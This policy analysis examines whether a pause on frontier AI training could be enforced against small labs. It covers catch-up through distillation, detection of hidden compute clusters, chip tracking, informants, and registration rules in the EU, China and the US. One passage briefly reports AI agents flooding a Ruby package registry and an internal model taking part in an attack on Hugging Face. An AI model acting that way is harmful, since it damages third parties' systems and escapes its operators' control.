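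Others think the gap has become less important in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for work of economic value, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. These models can also do some harmful ones. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, which is half a year behind the frontier, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

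The four-month figure is a rough guide to small labs, and it probably makes them look stronger than they are. It tracks the best open model at any moment, which may come from Alibaba, OpenAI or Google as well as from a startup. Moonshot and Z.ai, which have produced several of the recent leaders, have far more money than Arcee. Because the figure reflects only the best of dozens of developers, it also doesn't show how far behind the typical one is. It could also understate what small labs can do, because it leaves out any that keep their models private, as Safe Superintelligence might.

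A small lab can also start from an open-weight model, which is why MIRI's draft limits post-training. Kimi K2.5's developer has already done 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, so even a team of three can start with a model only months behind the leading ones. The team would need far more hardware to improve the model's general abilities than to adapt it to a particular task.

### What small labs borrow from the leaders

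According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and this is true even of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy some of what the leaders have learned. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined.

Arcee's $20 million also paid for some of this. The team spent about two months choosing a design, then trained two smaller models, partly for practice. Training the larger one took 512 chips for about 45 days. The first attempts to train Trinity Large were unstable, and the team had to change how the model distributes work among its parts.

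Arcee kept its research bill down by choosing methods that had already worked for other labs. Sirovatka and colleagues credit DeepSeek for the basic layer layout and for much of the way the model splits text into tokens. They cite evidence from Zhipu that one of their stabilising techniques works. Atkins says the company chose the Muon training algorithm because Moonshot had just used it in a successful Kimi model, and that it did so without the careful comparisons a richer lab would have made.

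Muon became popular among hobbyists who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. So Arcee borrowed methods largely from Chinese developers and an online community, and a pause confined to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have stopped neither. But the bigger ideas usually come from richer companies. Epoch AI's examples are the modern transformer-based language model, the laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models, all of which came from OpenAI or Google.

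Copying a leading system can take months, even when its developer discloses little about it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, helped by knowing that it could be done.

Small labs also train on the leaders' outputs. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them, a technique loosely called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs in this way, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

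Imitation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 97%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained to imitate it scored 94%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84%. On the science questions in GPQA, the same models scored 72%, 62% and 34%. Models trained by imitation also tend to do worse on tasks that need broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that the technique can make a developer's compute go several times further, but doubts that it makes up for having a tenth as much compute.

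It also does not replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Lambert argues that reasoning across many kinds of task requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower has to build its own practice tasks and pay for its own computation. Most of the training compute estimates above include little or none of this computation.

### Catching up with a paused frontier, and passing it

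If the leading companies stopped training tomorrow, followers would have a fixed target for the first time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns against assuming that a lab four months behind would reach it in four months. A four-month lag means that the leaders were at the follower's current level four months ago. How long the follower will take to catch up depends on its own compute, staff and methods.

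*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the leading models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year on its capability scale, through a combination of better methods and fast-growing compute. With compute held constant, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year. A lab that cannot get more chips would therefore improve at a little over half the leaders' pre-pause rate. It would need about seven months to make up a four-month lag and about 22 months to make up a one-year lag. The 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so making up the four-month lag could take anywhere from four months to almost two years.

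Scher and colleagues make similar guesses about pauses by whole countries. If the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

How quickly smaller labs catch up during a pause depends heavily on what the leading labs keep doing. If the leaders stop training but still sell access to their models, smaller labs can keep collecting outputs to train on, and some will catch up sooner than this arithmetic suggests. If the leaders also restrict access and stop publishing, smaller labs will have nothing new to imitate. They will still have the papers and open-weight models already released, which might be enough to reach the current frontier.

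Imitation becomes much less useful to a lab once it has caught up with the leaders. Epoch AI distinguishes three ways a lab with little compute can keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on their models' outputs. It thinks only invention gives such a lab a chance of overtaking the leaders.

Suppose a small lab can afford 10^25 FLOP, about four months on 1,000 H100s, and the leaders have stopped at 10^27. With leading models to copy, the lab might see its compute requirement fall by a factor of 16 each year, and it would match them after about 1.7 years. From there it has to rely on new methods. If these cut the requirement by a factor of 3 each year, a further advance equivalent to ten times more compute takes another 2.1 years. The whole process takes almost four years and, on the scale above, puts the lab ahead of where the leaders stopped by about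 eight months of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

Progress might well be slower than a factor of 3 a year, because the leading developers, who have made many of the important discoveries, would have stopped making them. At the more pessimistic study's rate of 2.2, the second stage would take 2.9 years instead of 2.1. The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow progress further.

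A small lab could also beat these estimates. DeepSeek invented several methods for saving compute, and Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of chips can push researchers towards riskier ideas, which take less compute to try in a small run. Engineers whose projects had stopped might bring their knowledge from the leading companies to a small lab. If those companies still sold access to their existing models, the lab could also use them to help with its programming and experiments.

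The easiest way for a small lab to speed up is to get more chips. Arcee increased its computing capacity 64-fold in half a year. Better methods that tripled efficiency each year would take almost four years to match that. The estimate above assumes the lab stays at 1,000 H100s for four years. With 100,000 of them, it could train at the leaders' scale in the same four months without any new ideas, but the chips would cost about $4 billion at $40,000 each, and someone would have to sell, house and power them.

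## Whether unregistered computing clusters can be found

Large computing clusters are hard to hide because an authority can look for the chip purchases, the building and the constant electricity use. A small lab leaves the same traces, but they are much easier to overlook. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten try to work out how small a cluster can be before an authority would probably miss it.

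### Monitoring, tracking and searching

Enforcement of a pause can be divided into three tasks. An authority has to make sure the chips it already monitors are used within the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

For chips already under monitoring, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on much the same checks as MIRI's draft treaty, with cutting a site's power as the last resort. Lowering the limit on training raises the cost of monitoring, which must then cover more owners, but it doesn't make any single chip harder to monitor.

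New chips can also be controlled, because few companies can make them. The industry depends on TSMC and ASML, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the fast memory that AI chips need. If an authority could not track every new chip to a registered site, it could stop production. When the limit is low, thieves need to steal fewer chips to exceed it, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking fails. Secret chip factories might become feasible one day, but they would be larger and easier to spot than the clusters they supplied.

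Enforcers cannot fall back on cutting the power to hidden chips, because they don't know which building houses them. The smaller a cluster is, the more its building looks like an ordinary one, and the more ordinary buildings enforcers have to rule out. If tracking of new chips works, enforcers only have to search successfully once, at the start of the pause, but that search has to cover every chip sold up to that day.

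There is good reason to start tracking chips early. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate and continued to do so, chips sold after tracking began would make up 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84% after two. But the number of untracked chips would stay the same, and a small lab needs very few.

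### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of that total.

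About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million belong to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group, and about 3.4 million belong to everyone else. Most of the owners outside the Chinese group are probably not hiding. Epoch AI says they include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own chips. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts (MW) of active data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so CoreWeave alone could be running the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s.

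Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They use that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very rough, since in April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated its "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the limit itself.

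Even a much better count of chips would not show whether small labs are hiding. A million missing chips would be enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips each. A single cluster of that size would hold 0.005% of the world's chips, far too few to show up as a gap in the count.

It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only about 15% of the world's AI chips, or some 3 million. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's team finds these sites from satellite images, building permits and other local documents. The catalogue has since grown to 96 data centres, and by Epoch AI's figures, the five with the most computing power hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents in total. Because the project looks only for large sites, we can't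 use the 15% to estimate how much a thorough government search could find, let alone how many labs have a few servers in a rented room.

### What satellites can see

Satellite images show only the outside of a building, so analysts look for cooling equipment. Epoch AI can count the fans on each cooling unit in images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each unit has 24 fans.

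Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built software in 2025 that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four sites is a small sample, and software that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

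Satellites probably become much less useful below 10 MW, because smaller sites can use ordinary cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which looks odd on a building of that size. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the sort of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, but they also photograph only the outside, and they need permission to fly over the site.

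### What electricity records can add

Training clusters draw nearly the same power day and night, while most offices use much less after closing time. An electricity company will notice a customer that draws a steady 10 MW, but it may not know what the customer does, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

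Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit all of them. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power draw of about 100 H100s. If each team inspected one site every working day, 120 teams could inspect 30,000 in a year. This would be a large programme, but not an absurd one for a coalition that included the United States and China.

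Those numbers cover only buildings already known to be data centres. The ten-person lab with 64 H100s would use about 80 kilowatts in a rented room. Millions of American businesses with refrigeration or overnight operations use about as much, so a search of electricity records would not single out the lab. The records could still help to check a tip, because a small office would not normally use 80 kilowatts overnight.

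Koopmanschap and Barten leave important legal obstacles out of their analysis. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to point a heat camera at a private home. The officers in that case were looking for the lamps of an indoor cannabis farm, which give off heat as racks of chips do. In 2018 a federal appeals court allowed the city of Naperville, Illinois, to record its residents' electricity use every 15 minutes, but warned that it might decide differently if the police had easier access to the data. Businesses generally have less protection than homes, but an American authority still could not assume that it may screen everyone's electricity use for signs of AI training.

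The paper also leaves out consumer graphics cards. This makes little difference for frontier training, which would take an enormous number of them, but it matters more if the limit is low.

### Why the strictest limits need more than satellites

The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes reach three of the proposed limits, assuming 10^15 useful FLOP per second per H100.

| Cluster | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
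|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 116 days | 3 years | 317 years |

MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the proposals, bans new training above 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in 12 days at a site that satellites would probably miss. A cluster of 100 could do it in less than four months. MIRI does not propose to rely on satellites alone, and other methods would probably have to find clusters this small.

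Satellites are much better suited to enforcing the ban at 10^27 FLOP that *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose. A cluster just too small for satellites to recognise reliably would need about three years to reach that limit, if training methods and chips stayed the same.

The relationship between detection and limits is simple:

lowest enforceable limit = largest cluster that might go unnoticed × 10^15 FLOP per second × time it could run unnoticed

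If clusters of up to 10,000 H100s might go unnoticed for a year, the lowest enforceable limit is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the authority can find every cluster above 1,000 chips, the limit can fall to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, again assuming that smaller clusters could run unnoticed for a year, it would have to find clusters of about 32 chips, or four servers. Satellites and electricity meters can't find clusters that small on their own, so an authority would also have to track the chips or get reports from people who know about the clusters.

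### Sales records

A small cluster may leave as much of a paper trail as a large one. At the price given earlier, a server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, and a legitimate seller will normally have an invoice with the buyer's name and a delivery address. Sales records are therefore the best lead on a rack in an ordinary building, at least while the first buyer still owns it. Scher and colleagues expect a country's own authorities to have easy access to data on what universities buy.

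Even outsiders can find very small purchases if the buyer publishes its contracts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for purchases of Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. That is fewer than the ten-person lab owns. But private startups do not usually publish their contracts, and an authority would need legal power to demand the seller's records.

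Sales records become less useful once chips change hands, as the smuggling of restricted chips into China shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

Epoch AI arrived at this figure in two ways. The first adds up publicly alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or overstated claims, and then scales up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by how much each seems to sell. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators notice, which Epoch AI guesses is 25% but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

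Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a total stock of perhaps 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Their central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. He started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the rough agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

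Two alleged schemes account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation has been proven, but any authority could compare a company's imports with the processors at its sites.

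Small deals are much less likely to attract this kind of attention. An order of about $120 million was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. A seller in China told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, which would be a sizeable cluster for a small lab. National statistics are even less helpful for finding clusters this small. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests a smuggling route but doesn't show who ended up with the chips.

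Export controls are a hard test of whether an authority can track chips, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and the Chinese government has little reason to help the United States find them. If China joined a pause, Chinese police and tax inspectors could question the buyers.

### Chips that report where they are

Congress may soon direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act, which contains this measure, to the annual defence bill. The bill has not yet become law.

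The requirement could turn out strict or quite loose. The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) would accept inspections, statements by the company or location signals from the chip itself. The version a House committee had approved 42 to 0 in March did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

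The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia privately told him it could comply, though he has nothing in writing and the company has not confirmed this. Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. So tracking seems feasible, at least in data centres whose owners cooperate.

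One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled for 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

This may be enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, which is what export controls require. Enforcing a pause also requires telling whether it is in a registered data centre or the office next door, so an authority would want a denser network of trusted computers, or a record that ties each chip to an owner and an address.

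Tracking could in principle work on a single rack, because each chip reports separately. But the act covers exports, so it would not affect a startup in Texas that bought its chips from an American dealer. The act would also do little to track the millions of chips already in use, unless their owners installed new software.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors can count the chips in a small office within an hour, but they first need to know where the office is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends inspecting suspect sites and combining this with satellite images, news reports, social media posts and information from the suppliers of other data centre equipment. According to the paper, inspectors would probably struggle against sites with very good security. For small labs, most of these leads will be missing, since the installation of three new servers, for example,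 would not be reported in the news.

People who know about a lab can report it whatever its size, but a small lab has fewer of them. Suppose *n* people know that a lab is breaking the rules, and each independently has a chance *p* of reporting it in a given year:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person in an unregistered group has a 2% chance of reporting it, a team of three has about a 6% chance of being reported, a company of 30 about 45%, and one of 300 nearly 100%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, although colleagues influence one another. Landlords, electricians, chip dealers and former employees may also know enough to be suspicious, so a lab of ten could easily have 20 potential informants.

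Rewards might persuade more informants to come forward. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which still needed approval from the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants on illegal chip exports would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. The Commerce Department's export control bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The act would also protect informants' identities and prohibit employers from retaliating. According to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, other American programmes already offer some rewards, including under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf.

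A reward tied to the fine is worth most when the offender is big. Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. A fine of $100 million would bring an informant between $10 million and $30 million. If the ten-person lab were fined the value of its chips, about $2 million, the informant would get $200,000 to $600,000. That is still a lot of money for an employee, but the informant might get nothing if the lab went bankrupt before paying. A pause law could solve this by guaranteeing a minimum payment from public funds. The guarantee would also attract more false reports, and an investigation would be expensive for a small lab that had done nothing wrong.

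### Training across many sites

The volunteer networks that train models across many sites do it openly. Training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The model performed roughly as well as the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released 16 months earlier. In 2025 Prime Intellect's contributors further trained an Alibaba model over the internet and reported modest improvements in mathematics and programming.

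A larger project, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training. Its developers compared its results with those of the largest Llama 2 model, which was by then more than two and a half years old.

Compute in these projects therefore grew about eightfold in 16 months. If that continued, a project of this kind would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028, but two projects are too few to establish a trend. Prime Intellect seems to prefer ordinary clusters for its most ambitious work. It trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips in one cluster and supplied the cluster for Arcee's Trinity Large.

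Someone who wanted to avoid registration might accept the disadvantages of distributed training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that distributed training could weaken limits based on cluster size. He recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and limits on both the memory and the computing power of unregistered clusters. Accountants would look for the operation's spending, since somebody has to pay for it however many buildings the chips are in.

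MIRI has added such a memory limit to its draft. A cluster must now be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips. The limit also forces the operation to use more sites, so more technicians would know about it and an inspection of any one site might expose the rest. MIRI's estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to training runs much larger than anyone has tried.

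The change also affects honest small labs. Newer chips have more memory per unit of computing power. An ordinary server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, so a lab that owned just one would have to register it.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

In spring 2021, Chinese authorities began shutting down cryptocurrency mining, in which specialised computers earn digital coins by solving numerical puzzles. They banned it nationwide that September. The crackdown is probably the best-documented attempt by a large country to stop a whole category of computing.

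The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimated that China's share of bitcoin mining fell from 46% in April 2021 to zero in July and August. The share was back at about 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the industry data service Hashrate Index put the share at about 14%.

The total computing power of the bitcoin network, which anyone can estimate from its public records, fell by about half between May and early July 2021. It recovered by the end of the year as miners moved their machines abroad or miners elsewhere added new ones.

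China's exact share is much less certain. The Cambridge researchers relied on mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, for data on where members connected to the internet. The participating pools covered only a minority of the network, and the recorded locations can be wrong. The researchers thought that some Chinese miners had probably kept mining during the months when the figures showed none.

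A rough calculation supports these figures. The September figure corresponds to about 3 × 10^19 puzzle attempts per second. A good machine at the time made about 10^14, so the total was equivalent to about 300,000 machines. Nobody could have installed that many in a month. At about 3 kilowatts each, they would have used around 900 MW, as much as nearly 700,000 H100s. If the figures are even roughly right, a government with extensive control over its electricity companies failed to find or stop a very large amount of forbidden computing.

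AI training should be easier to police than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so ten of them earn a tenth as much as a hundred, but AI chips have to work together on one model, and a few isolated ones are of little use for a large training run. A miner is paid in coins almost immediately, while a hidden lab has to spend money for months and then attracts attention if it sells the result. Nobody had been tracking mining machines from the factory when the mining ban began, whereas AI chips could be tracked before a pause.

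Electricity records are more useful for finding cryptocurrency miners than AI labs, because an AI lab draws much less power for the same money. A megawatt of mining machines cost a few million dollars in 2021, while the roughly 770 H100s that a megawatt can power cost about $24 million. Some local officials in China may also have tolerated miners because they bought surplus electricity, and officials who hope to attract AI companies might likewise tolerate unregistered clusters.

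The mining figures also measure total activity, whereas a pause depends on the size of the largest hidden cluster that can work on one model. A total of 300,000 machines could have been 30 huge sites or 30,000 small ones. China could achieve much of what it wanted by reducing the total, even if thousands of small operations survived.

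## Whether unknown developers register, or are reported by their suppliers

Authorities would have far fewer clusters to search for if developers declared themselves, or if the companies that rent out chips reported their customers. The European Union, China and the United States have all tried some form of registration for AI. Most of their rules apply only when a developer releases an AI system or prepares to, so the authority learns of the system little earlier than the public does. A few apply when training starts or earlier, but they depend on the developer coming forward.

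### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises such models. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows two weeks from the day the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

In most cases the duty should arise before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so they should estimate the total before they start the main run. The two weeks begin if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP; otherwise, developers should keep counting as they train.

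If the company with 1,000 H100s plans a 120-day run, it expects to use 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission should receive notice at least a hundred days before the run crosses the threshold. If the company plans a 100-day run and decides on day 100 to add 20 days, the two weeks it has to notify the Commission start that day. The notice could then arrive on day 114, two days before the run crosses the threshold.

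The duty covers only "providers", meaning those who place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* calls it uncertain whether the act applies to a model that is still in development or used only internally. Some legal scholars argue that a model meant for the European market must comply from the start of development, with enforcement starting only at launch. A lab that does not release its models could still reasonably conclude that it has no duty to notify.

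This uncertainty affects famous companies too. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came mainly from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but LawAI thinks the legal duty to report it arose more naturally from GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model involved in the attack, which OpenAI released that month. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages. In the spring, European authorities had very little insight into Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

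If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model itself, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to candidates. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* also mentions a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. Those companies can report a model only once they have access to it. Before release, the Commission would mostly depend on reports from employees, and a team of three has few people who could make one.

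The act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, with exceptions for trade secrets, but there seems to be no public count of notifications. The number of notifications should be growing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the months after April, and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

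Some of those models will be well behind the best. Their developers can argue in the notification that their model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk, but they must supply the evidence and must meet the full obligations while the Commission decides.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

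Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Others, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. This is encouraging, because the office had evidently identified companies that had not come to it. But it probably found them through their products, since the duty to publish a summary applies to models on the market.

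Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. A request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law.

The duty to publish a summary starts at a much lower level of training compute than the duty to notify. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, so the duty covers many small developers. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it because the models below 10^23 FLOP on its list of examples came from non-commercial groups that had trained them only for research.

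Outside researchers have tried to measure compliance with this duty. On 7 August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 published summaries and about 20 models that lacked a required summary, so about a third were missing. The count excluded models that do not have to comply yet. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1.

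AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models. Among non-Chinese companies, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because it considered one document enough for both. AIAL may have missed a few summaries, because some were very hard to find.

A third is therefore a rough estimate of non-compliance only among developers whose models the researchers already knew about. A lab that nobody had heard of would not be in either the 39 or the 20. The count also dates from the first week of enforcement, when some companies may have been waiting to see whether anyone would ask.

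### China's filing system

China has a much longer register. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes most chatbots, and there is no compute threshold. The applicant must assess the service's security, which largely means checking its training data and answers for forbidden content. A 2024 technical standard specified a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

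By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. By November 2025 the total was above 600. Local offices keep a separate register of applications that use a model somebody else has already filed, which had 105 entries at the end of 2024. Both lists count services rather than developers, and one company can have several services.

The regulator learns about unfiled services partly through the businesses that distribute them. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store. Local officials also look for offenders. In 2024, authorities in Chongqing disciplined a small local company that had offered access to ChatGPT without an assessment or a filing.

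A national campaign against the misuse of AI began in April 2025 and dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in its first phase, several times as many as the register contained. It targeted unfiled services, but also apps that undress people in photographs or clone voices without consent. The regulator did not say how many of the 3,500 had failed to file, so the share of services that evade the register is unknown. Still, the number suggests that many small sellers put AI products on the market without much thought for the rules.

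The Chinese system works as well as it does because a public service needs users, and officials can find any service that users can. But a developer can train a model without any users, and the rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train models for years without filing. Developers must file before launch, so the regulator may learn of a new lab some months before the public does, but the model usually exists by then.

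### The American reporting rule and New York's register

For about 15 months, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the US Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

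In September 2024 the department proposed to make this a quarterly report that would include activities planned for the next six months. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. Officials could have tracked so few companies through the business press, and one that did not report would have been conspicuous. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

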